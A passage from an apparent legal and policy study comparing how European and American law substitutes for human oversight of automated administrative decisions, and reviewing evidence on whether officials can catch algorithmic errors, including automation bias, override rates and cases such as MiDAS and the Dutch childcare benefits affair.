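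This is more permissive than Germany's § 35a or the reserve of humanity, and it could plausibly be an equivalent safeguard, because it puts officials where their judgement is most likely to change the result. Its weakness is that somebody or something has to notice that a case is atypical, and the expert system issued the Päraküla permits because it could not. Software that sends difficult cases to officials will detect only the difficulties its designers thought of. Others have to be found in some other way, for instance when an applicant or neighbour points them out.

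The Tallinn Administrative Court had been less demanding in a similar dispute in December 2022. The claimants argued that the Board could not leave discretion to AI. The Board replied that its processing was semi-automatic and that officials set the criteria and controlled the results. The court found the claimants sufficiently protected because, if some parameters were unclear, a case could move from the simplified procedure to a full one, which includes human intervention. That reasoning has the same weakness, since in Päraküla the parameters were clear but one was missing.

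For some years, Estonia also had a simpler safeguard. According to its 2018 contribution to ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, the software issued only favourable decisions, and an official took over whenever it could not approve an application. A program that cannot refuse anyone needs much less supervision to protect applicants, although it can still waste public money. But the unemployment insurance fund, which has granted benefits automatically since October 2019, has also refused them automatically since February 2023. Its decisions include instructions for contesting them, so the fund now relies on appeals for some of the protection that officials used to give.

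Another Estonian case resembles Mrs Ratatouille's. A Mr Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through a police portal that would not accept his application without a psychiatrist's certificate, and waiting times were too long for him to get one before the deadline. An official at a counter would have had to take the incomplete form, because Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act obliges authorities to accept such applications and set a date for completing them. The Supreme Court excused his late application. The majority did not hold the portal's design unlawful, but the dissent thought such portals should accept incomplete forms and help people correct them. On the dissenting view, software could replace the helpful official fairly well. Under the majority's approach, someone like Mrs Ratatouille might have to go to court for help that a clerk would have given her quickly.

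Estonia may soon replace some of this case law with general rules. In June 2026 a committee of the Riigikogu (2026), the Estonian parliament, was preparing the second reading of a government bill on automated administrative acts. In February the University of Tartu's law faculty had complained in *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026) that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the bill's effects on fundamental rights.

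### Finland: written rules and a published decision

In 2023 Finland adopted general legislation on automated administrative decisions by amending its Administrative Procedure Act and its act on information management in public administration. Concerns about responsibility had prompted the reform. Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and in 2019 a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's automated decisions, partly because it was unclear which officials were liable for them.

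Under the new rules, an authority may automate a decision if it has judged in advance that such cases need no individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that do and the software only completes the decision. The software must follow rules that people have drawn up beforehand from the applicable law, which in practice excludes programs that derive their own rules from data. Before it starts, the authority must document the rules, arrange quality control, and adopt and publish a decision that introduces the process and identifies who is responsible for it. The authority must also say in each automated decision that it was automated. Private individuals must normally be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and an official must handle the request.

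Of the arrangements compared here, Finland's comes closest to a complete substitute, mainly because it combines several safeguards. It could also count as an express rule on human oversight, since it requires people to write the rules, watch the process and handle the exceptions. The bonus platform could probably operate under it if someone added the missing reasons and a way to have the refusal reconsidered. The kiosk program could do so only if an official had first assessed Ms Tramp's circumstances. But the Finnish rules have the same weakness as Estonia's, because the authority judges in advance which cases need individual consideration and may be wrong about a case nobody foresaw.

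### Austria: the signature and the statute that replaces it

In Austria, § 18 of the General Administrative Procedure Act requires administrative decisions to carry a signature or electronic proof of who approved them. Zußner (2026) explains in *Austria* that without this approval there is legally no decision. The rule has a constitutional background in Article 20 of the Federal Constitutional Law, which entrusts the administration to officers who answer to their superiors. Austrian lawyers take these officers to be human beings.

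In 1980 Austria's Constitutional Court considered whether municipalities could use a shared computer centre to produce their decisions. It compared the computer to other aids, such as outside typists, and required each decision to be traceable to the will of the body responsible for it. The court said the authority could ensure this by approving the centre's printouts, or by approving the program itself if the computer's operator could not influence the result.

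This is perhaps the most careful argument for equivalence in the whole debate, because it states when approving a program is as good as approving a decision. If a program grants a fixed sum to everyone whose income is below a certain amount, whoever approves it has in effect settled every case, and reading the printouts adds nothing except a chance to spot wrong data. The reasoning depends on the program doing what the approver could foresee. Zußner points out that the court has dealt only with deterministic systems. Some Austrian scholars would require fresh approval for each functional change in a machine-learning system, as with a software update. Others, whom he follows, think the original approval can cover later adaptations if the task remains sufficiently attributable to the person who gave it. That may be enough to say whose decision it is, but it no longer follows that this person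 has settled each case. In Estonia, Pilving and Mikiver (2020), in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, also saw self-learning algorithms as the real challenge, though they accepted that simpler programs can break the law too. (The *kratt* is a helper in Estonian folklore whom its owner has to keep an eye on, and Estonians now use the word for AI.)

Because § 18 requires a signature, a legislature that wants automated decisions has to provide for them. Under § 96 of Austria's Federal Fiscal Code, the head of the tax authority named on a computer-produced tax decision counts as having approved it if nobody signed it. Similar provisions apply to student grants and agricultural subsidies. This legal fiction works well if the signature is meant to establish which authority issued the decision and against whom the taxpayer can appeal. It does not make anyone look at the decision before it goes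 out, and neither does a signature from someone who hasn't read it.

Zußner derives two conditions from the Austrian constitution that apply in addition to the fiction. First, the affected person must be able to comment before or during the automated procedure, or the authority must be able to suspend that procedure and have a human decide instead. Second, the decision must contain adequate reasons. Both conditions must be met before any appeal. Ferrari Zumbini presents the suspension as something a recipient can demand, but in Zußner's account it is only one of several ways to provide a hearing. A system that pauses, accepts a comment and then continues by itself would also suffice if it can take the comment into account.

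### Spain: naming the responsible bodies in advance

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 treats an automated act as an act of the public administration even though no civil servant has taken part. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that this settles who the act's legal author is. The authority must also name in advance the bodies that program and supervise the system and the body that counts as responsible if someone challenges a decision.

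An applicant in Spain therefore does not have to find out whether the ministry, a regional office or a software supplier was responsible for the refusal. This may assign responsibility better than a signature does, because the supervisors named in advance can change the system, whereas the official who signs a refusal often cannot. Ferrari Zumbini also reports that Royal Decree 203/2021 requires offices to publish their automated acts with a description of the mechanisms, data and logic they use.

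Article 41 has no equivalent of the Estonian rule on atypical cases or the Austrian hearing, so an applicant has to look for such protections in the general law of procedure. The article also does not specify how good the supervision has to be. A body listed on a website as a program's supervisor would satisfy much of the wording even if it had neither the staff nor the data to supervise the program.

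### Sampling in the United Kingdom

Ferrari Zumbini suggests that sampling and quality control may be enough in Britain, because the common law has a flexible standard that oversight be sufficient for the decision at stake. Whether sampling is sufficient depends on the kind of error it is meant to find.

Suppose a program issues 100,000 refusals a year and 2% of them are wrong. Officials who carefully check 500 at random can expect to find about ten wrong ones. The authority then knows it has a problem, and if the ten errors have a common cause, it can correct the program and reopen all the affected cases. In that case, sampling may work better than having officials read every file but never share what they find. If the ten errors have nothing in common, the authority can correct only those ten, and about 1,990 people remain wrongly refused.

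Rare errors are harder to find. If an error affects a share *p* of decisions, a random sample of *n* decisions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of including at least one affected decision. For an error that affects one applicant in a thousand, that chance is about 39% with a sample of 500, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 files. These figures assume that checkers recognise the error when they see it. People in unusual situations, who have most to gain from individual attention, are the least likely to appear in a sample. An authority can partly correct for this by drawing more files from small groups or from cases in which the program's output was uncertain.

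### Logging and traceability

Traceability means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct the steps behind an automated outcome. Ferrari Zumbini compares such records to the minutes and files of an ordinary procedure. Italy's 2025 law requires public administrations to make their use of AI traceable, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. British law imposes no general duty to keep logs, but an authority that has to defend a decision in court will want them.

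Records help with several parts of oversight. If a program keeps rejecting one type of application, the logs will show the pattern and the authority can investigate. A log of a learning system's inputs, version and output is less useful for explaining a decision, because it shows what happened but not necessarily why.

The content of the records matters just as much. In Estonia, public bodies exchange data through a system called X-Road, in which every access leaves a "footprint" showing who used which data and when. A record that the unemployment fund consulted someone's employment history on Tuesday helps to detect snooping, but it does not explain how the fund's program calculated the benefit. Ferrari Zumbini therefore goes too far in inferring from these footprints that algorithmic operations in Estonia always leave a trail that allows someone to reconstruct the process.

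A log also corrects nothing until someone with the power to act reads it, so traceability is more a tool for overseers than a replacement for them. Unlike a human overseer, however, a log can provide evidence against the overseer. In June 2022, local authorities in the Chinese province of Henan gave red COVID codes to hundreds of people who wanted to travel to Zhengzhou to protest over a banking fraud. The codes barred them from transport and public places. Officials had overridden the health system, whose own assessment would have served the protesters better. The affair became public through social media and ended with disciplinary measures against some mid-level officials. Tamper-proof records would have protected the protesters better than more human control, but only if an independent body had existed to inspect the records.

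### Systems without an express rule in Central and Eastern Europe

*The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe* (Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli, 2025) compares twelve countries and reports that Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have well-developed national rules on human involvement. Latvia allows fully automated decisions only if the law leaves no discretion, and requires human review in complex cases. It makes an exception for automated traffic fines, on the ground that technology can establish such offences clearly enough. Albania, Serbia and Turkey, which are outside the EU, have no specific provision requiring human involvement. In place of such a rule, people there can use the general remedies against administrative decisions.

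The study nonetheless lists compulsory human involvement among the requirements that all twelve systems have established "to varying extents". This is hard to reconcile with its finding about the three non-EU countries. For the EU members, it concludes from Article 22 of the GDPR that significant automated decisions are always open to human intervention, but Article 22 does not expressly guarantee this for decisions authorised by law. The protection may therefore be weaker than the study suggests in Bulgaria and Romania, where the legislatures have not adapted their general procedure acts to automation.

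Croatia has a substitute similar to Austria's. Since 2021, an electronic seal has been able to authenticate a decision in place of an official's signature. Authorities mainly use automated tools in procedures that they start themselves and that require no further information from the person concerned, such as tax collection. This restriction reduces the need for a hearing, though a taxpayer may well know something that the tax office does not.

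It is still an open question whether any of these arrangements protects people as well as an official would. Public authorities in Albania, Romania and Serbia still automate few individual decisions, so the absence of scandals there is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Only Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have had some litigation, often about insufficient explanations, and almost all the country experts reported a lack of decided cases. None of the twelve countries offers the substitute of an express right to see the code.

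### Two American arguments for judging decisions by their quality

The theoretical case for substitutes is strongest in the United States, where courts have long decided what due process requires by weighing the benefits of a procedure against its burdens. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr examined whether federal agencies could use machine learning to make decisions and found no intrinsic legal bar. They did not consider the rule against delegating power a serious obstacle, because officials would have to state the algorithm's objective precisely. They reached the same view of due process, which American courts assess with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing, after weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely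 value of an additional safeguard, and the burden on the government.

In the restaurant bonus example, if an official's check of each refusal prevents one wrongful loss of €5,000 in every hundred cases, the check is worth €50 per refusal under this test. If it costs €30, the authority should probably provide it. If better software leaves only one such error in every thousand refusals, the check is worth only €5, and the argument for the official disappears. On this view, accuracy can replace oversight because the purpose of oversight is to prevent error.

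Even if the law does not intrinsically bar automated decisions, a particular system can still be unlawful. In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to take their school district to trial over a secret formula that scored their performance, because they had no way to verify their scores. The ruling fits Coglianese and Lehr's position quite well, since publishing the formula might have resolved the court's concern.

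Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, went further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for such a right: that people decide more accurately, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines do not reason properly or treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm third parties or society. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Human officials make mistakes, hold prejudices and cannot always explain why they decided as they did. Huq instead proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover errors, discrimination and privacy.

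In statistics, a program is calibrated if the outcomes it predicts happen as often as it says they will. About 80% of the kiosks to which it gives an 80% chance of failing should fail. Huq's right is wider than this, but the narrow meaning is enough to show a difficulty. If the program is perfectly calibrated and a council refuses a licence to 1,000 applicants with an 80% chance of failing, about 200 of them would have succeeded, and Ms Tramp may be one of them. A right to a well-calibrated decision gives her a claim against a bad program, but not against a good one that is wrong about her. Huq's supporters can reply that an official would probably have been wrong about more than 200.

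Huq's right would also be difficult to enforce. An individual applicant can say that nobody read her letter, but to prove that a program is badly calibrated she needs data on thousands of other people and somebody to analyse them. The right would therefore depend on regulators, organisations or court-appointed experts, so it would move human oversight elsewhere more than remove it.

Supporters of automated checks also argue that critics tend to compare them with review by a careful official with ample time, when the real alternative in many mass procedures is no review. For example, if a second program examined all 100,000 refusals and sent 3,000 doubtful ones to staff, it may catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise have found, even if it missed others. This argument is convincing where nobody checks the decisions now, but less so where an authority dismissed its reviewers to pay for the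 software. Whether human reviewers are available depends partly on budget choices, which a court or legislature does not have to accept as given.

### Matching the safeguards to the purposes

The ratings in the table reflect what each arrangement's own rules provide, assuming authorities follow them. Other duties, such as the general duty to give reasons, may provide some of what those rules lack.

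| Arrangement | Finding a faulty rule | Catching a mistake in one file | Fitting the decision to the person | Explaining the decision | Fixing responsibility | Respecting dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: authority answers for parameters, official decides atypical cases | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Finland: written rules, quality control, free reconsideration | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Good | Partial |
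| Austria: signature | Missing | Partial | Partial | Missing | Good | Partial |
| Austria: approval by statutory fiction | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Good | Missing |
| Spain: responsible bodies named, mechanism published | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Good | Missing |
| United Kingdom: sampling and quality control | Good | Partial | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
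| Logging | Partial | Partial | Missing | Partial | Partial | Missing |

Responsibility is the easiest purpose of human oversight to serve by other means, and the attribution rules of Austria and Spain do little more than assign it. Other safeguards are also good at catching faulty rules in an automated system, because such rules leave patterns that testing and sampling can detect. They are only a partial substitute when the mistake is in a single file, since somebody has to notice it before the decision or the applicant has to discover it afterwards and complain. Estonia and Finland do well at fitting decisions to people only because they keep officials for the cases that need them, so for this purpose they still rely on human oversight, but only in some cases.

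The ratings also depend on the kind of decision. In a bound decision based on reliable data, nothing needs to be tailored to the person, so a gap in that column matters little. The Spanish arrangement, combined with some sampling, could be adequate for Mrs Ratatouille's bonus if the platform gave reasons and let her correct the form, but it would be quite inadequate for Ms Tramp's licence.

### Dignity and individual justice

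None of these substitutes answers the objection that a machine should not judge a human being at all. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, made a related criticism of the *Mathews* test early on, arguing that a calculation of errors and costs leaves out what a procedure means to the person who goes through it.

Defenders of substitutes can reply that the objection applies to fewer decisions than it seems. A program that compares a turnover figure with a threshold hardly judges Mrs Ratatouille, and few people feel degraded when a computer works out their tax. The objection is much stronger for a program that assesses Ms Tramp's personal circumstances and advises against giving her a kiosk. Defenders can also point out that human decisions are not always respectful. An official who spends twenty seconds on a file before confirming the software's refusal shows the applicant no more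 respect than full automation would. Real attention takes time, and if every case has to have it, people who need money for rent may wait months, which is not obviously more dignified.

These replies narrow the objection but do not refute it. Coglianese himself conceded part of it in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), arguing that automation may make government more accurate and accountable but less empathic. He suggested that automation could also free staff to spend time with the people who need it. That will depend on whether authorities use the savings this way or employ fewer people.

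A more specific objection appeals to individual justice, which Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), describes as the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from others. A learning program cannot do this because it relies only on patterns from earlier cases. Binns therefore thinks only human judgement can serve individual justice, though he recognises that this may conflict with treating people consistently.

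Officials generalise too. A licensing officer who has seen six kiosks fail near a building site will be sceptical about the seventh. But the officer can learn something about this particular kiosk that makes the comparison irrelevant, such as that the building site will become a railway station in spring. Current language models can take in such a fact too, though Binns's supporters can still say that a model revises its estimate based on patterns in other texts. It is not clear how much this should matter to Ms Tramp if the revised estimate is right.

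An authority could meet much of both objections by letting applicants request an official's review, as taxpayers can by using a box on Germany's tax form. This would give human attention to those who want it. It would also help with atypical cases, because applicants can often identify what is unusual about their case better than any sorting program can. It would work less well for people who do not understand what the box is for, and they may be the ones who need an official most.

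## The view that officials cannot do what oversight rules ask

A taxpayer who asks an official to review an automated decision expects the official to notice if the software has made a mistake. Most arguments for human oversight depend on this expectation, but legislators have seldom tested it. Sceptics who examined the research on how people work with automated advice concluded that officials are poor at noticing such mistakes. They also think that requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe.

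### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022) makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism does not extend to people who test a system before launch or monitor it as a whole.

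Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green's criticism of these restrictions relies little on psychology. In high-stakes areas, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes nothing. An authority that is covered can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything.

Another fourteen documents emphasise that officials are free to override the software. On this point, Green relies on studies in which people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice. Police officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants whom the tool would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with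 the same score.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Between them, they expect the overseer to have the power to disagree, to understand the system and to weigh all the relevant information. Green thinks this is still not enough. Officials often already have the power to disagree and use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Even people who do not simply defer to a risk score give risk more weight than they otherwise would, often without realising it.

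These findings reflect a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An authority buys software because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Suppose a program is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions and an official working alone in 85%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the program will be right in about 77% of those disagreements. An official who overrides the program at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%. To improve on the program, she has to recognise the cases in which she has relevant information that it lacks.

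### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise systems that authorities should have improved or abandoned. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but was satisfied because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless. The court's doubts were a reason to examine the program more closely.

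Agencies and suppliers can do the same. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of a program that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the person who takes the blame is there because of an oversight policy.

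Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, suggests that lawmakers find such rules attractive because a human overseer is easy to add to a procedure and anyone can see whether there is one. She warns that oversight may turn into "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation but fails to protect fundamental rights. She still holds that fair procedure depends on a person's discretion and on the feeling of being heard, and thinks lawmakers should work out what they want from the person before they require one.

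Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. For the kiosk licence, such a list would assign the traffic data to the program and the unusual circumstances to the official. Policymakers fall into the trap when they assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both, when it may just as well combine their weaknesses. The program handles unusual cases badly, and an official who has seen it give sensible advice two hundred times in a row may have stopped looking for them. Crootof and her co-authors would therefore regulate the person and the software as one system, as American law does for railways and nuclear reactors.

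In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compared the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They recommend asking what effect the person has on the decision and whether there is evidence of it.

### What an override rate can show

Authorities sometimes point to overrides as such evidence. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and officials override 1%. That makes 500 wrong recommendations and 100 overrides, so even if every override is justified, the officials catch only 20% of the errors. In general, the share of errors they catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

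The true figure is probably lower, because some overrides will be unjustified. In a yes-or-no decision, an unjustified override turns a right answer into a wrong one, so checking improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are justified. If half of the 100 overrides are justified, the officials correct 50 errors and introduce 50 new ones, which leaves 500 wrong decisions, as many as before. If they override at random, they correct about five errors and introduce about 95, raising the total to 590.

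The same 1% override rate would be no cause for concern if the program erred in only one case in a thousand. An authority therefore can learn little from an override rate unless it also knows the error rate, which it can estimate only by examining a sample of decisions thoroughly. Counting overrides also ignores how serious the errors were, and 100 overrides that prevent the most serious mistakes might be well worth the cost of the checks.

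European and British data protection guidance nonetheless treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green considers this a mistake. He thinks that if a program is so unreliable that officials have to override it regularly, the authority should improve it or stop using it. His point is sound for systems with frequent errors, but even a good program makes some errors, and an official who never overrides it will correct none of them.

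### Recent experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They then trained programs to predict from personal data who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version left both out.

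In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each made twelve choices between two of these applicants. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either the fair or the generic program. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers also told them whether their program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Without a program, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair program they no longer did, and with the discriminatory one they discriminated against women. But they followed neither program closely. Even when the program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the program.

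Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automated advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Participants ignored the software a great deal and still absorbed some of its bias. This makes the result more troubling for oversight rules, because a warning against excessive trust would not have addressed the problem. The researchers also conclude that participants overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences, though those preferences influenced their choices no more with a program than without one. Officials might behave differently, since they decide under a statute, while participants chose between strangers for a few euros. But in follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and an official with a target for reducing fraud could face a similar conflict.

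An American experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to public administration. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

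| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The suggestions helped on average, but caseworkers accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. On the easy questions, where they were most accurate without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On the hard questions, they got only 65% of answers right even when every suggestion was correct, compared with 22% in the control group. However, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, whereas caseworkers at work could consult the manual.

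In the group with the best chatbots, caseworkers did much better than unaided colleagues but about 20 percentage points worse than the chatbot. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and others, that found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, including in decision tasks. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better than either alone when it was not. If this holds for administrative decisions, human checks will add less accuracy as the software improves. But an official using software can do worse than the software and still do better than the official would alone, so these results are a stronger argument against having officials check excellent software than against giving them software to consult.

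Some people judge automated advice better than others do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because people who choose West Point may already differ from others.

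The participants' stake in the task probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias involved experts doing tasks in their own field. Green's statement that the "vast majority" of research shows people failing may therefore partly reflect who is easiest to recruit.

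### Dutch civil servants and Allegheny County

Two older studies looked at people who work for public authorities. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how far people followed predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no automation bias in the first two, which had 605 and 904 participants. In the second, however, participants showed "selective adherence", meaning they followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about a group. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither tendency. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

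This is only partly reassuring. Participants in the experiments did not defer to algorithms more than to experts, but they may have deferred too much to both. Awareness from a national scandal may also fade once new staff replace those who lived through it.

The best evidence against this view comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score. For a time, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

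The workers in this study were handling real reports, and nobody had told them that the program was malfunctioning. Green mentions the study in half a sentence before citing contrary evidence, which seems too little for a finding that contradicts his general claim. However, the study covers only one office, and the staff there did not have to rely on the score alone. They knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that did not fit that information.

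### Michigan, the Dutch benefits affair and Henan

Data from Michigan allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that checked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with those of employers. When it found a discrepancy, it often sent questions to an online account that the claimant no longer used, and treated the lack of a reply as a sign of fraud. Claimants then had to repay the benefit and could owe a penalty of four times the amount. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that MiDAS alone decided 40,195 fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that 85% of these findings were wrong. Of another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong.

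Taken at face value, human involvement roughly halved the error rate. But the comparison is weak because the agency did not assign cases to people at random, and staff may have received the cases with clearer evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click. Whatever the explanation, nearly 10,000 wrong accusations got past a person, so sceptics of oversight can cite the error rate that remained, just as supporters can cite the reduction.

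The Dutch tax authority used a program to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefit, and an official examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why a score was high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who knew only that a family's score was high had nothing specific to check, and could keep searching the file until they found something missing. Under the strict practice of the time, parents could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a small irregularity. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

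The affair provides little evidence about whether a properly informed official can oversee a program, because the authority had withheld information the officials needed. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar failure in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where instruments showed an open valve as closed and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Blaming the operators would not have changed the control room. Better-informed officials would not have solved everything in the Dutch case, since the harsh repayment practice did not come from the software.

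In Henan, Chinese officials switched health codes to red to stop defrauded bank customers from protesting. The officials understood what the software did and, rather than defer to it, overrode it to confine people it would have let travel. Their actions would have satisfied a rule that only requires officials to be able to override the software. The judges who override risk scores to detain more defendants are acting within the law, so the cases are hardly equivalent, but both show that a rule on overrides has to specify what officials may use them for and that someone has to check the overrides too.

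### Working conditions that help officials find errors

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of the sceptics' argument. It considers it unlikely that merely having a person present will prevent wrongful outcomes, and it wants authorities to structure oversight carefully. For public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend dedicated staff with enough time, training, suitable tools and support for overturning decisions. They admit that existing research does not establish which techniques work best for benefits. They also cite Green to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, although Green argues nearly the opposite in the cited article.

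The evidence for particular working conditions varies in strength:

- **Deciding first.** Green reports experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before they saw its suggestion. This seems easy to introduce for a kiosk licence, though it removes much of the time that the program was supposed to save.
- **Independent information.** The hotline staff in Allegheny had it and the Dutch officials lacked an explanation of the score, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.
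- **Easy correction.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An authority that demands a written justification only for overrides therefore discourages them, although it also discourages careless ones. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.
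- **Feedback.** The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the program's had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override. In its summary of the work, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.
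- **Enough time.** A Nevada referee with five minutes for an unemployment appeal can hardly read the file, whatever the training. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that pauses which look inefficient may be what makes room for discretion.

An official who checks a highly accurate program will rarely find an error and may stop looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Current AI systems make this problem worse because their errors often look plausible.

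Airport security scanners occasionally project the image of a weapon onto a harmless bag, which keeps staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A benefits office could likewise insert test cases with recommendations it knows are wrong, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. The share of these errors that officials catch would be far more informative than the number of files they open. For example, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who supervised AI programs that write software, found that participants ran tests and inspected the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a great deal.

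### Green's alternative: justify the system first

Green wants authorities to justify a system before they adopt it, an approach he calls institutional oversight. He does not want algorithms to decide alone. The authority would first show in a written report that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, transparent tests.

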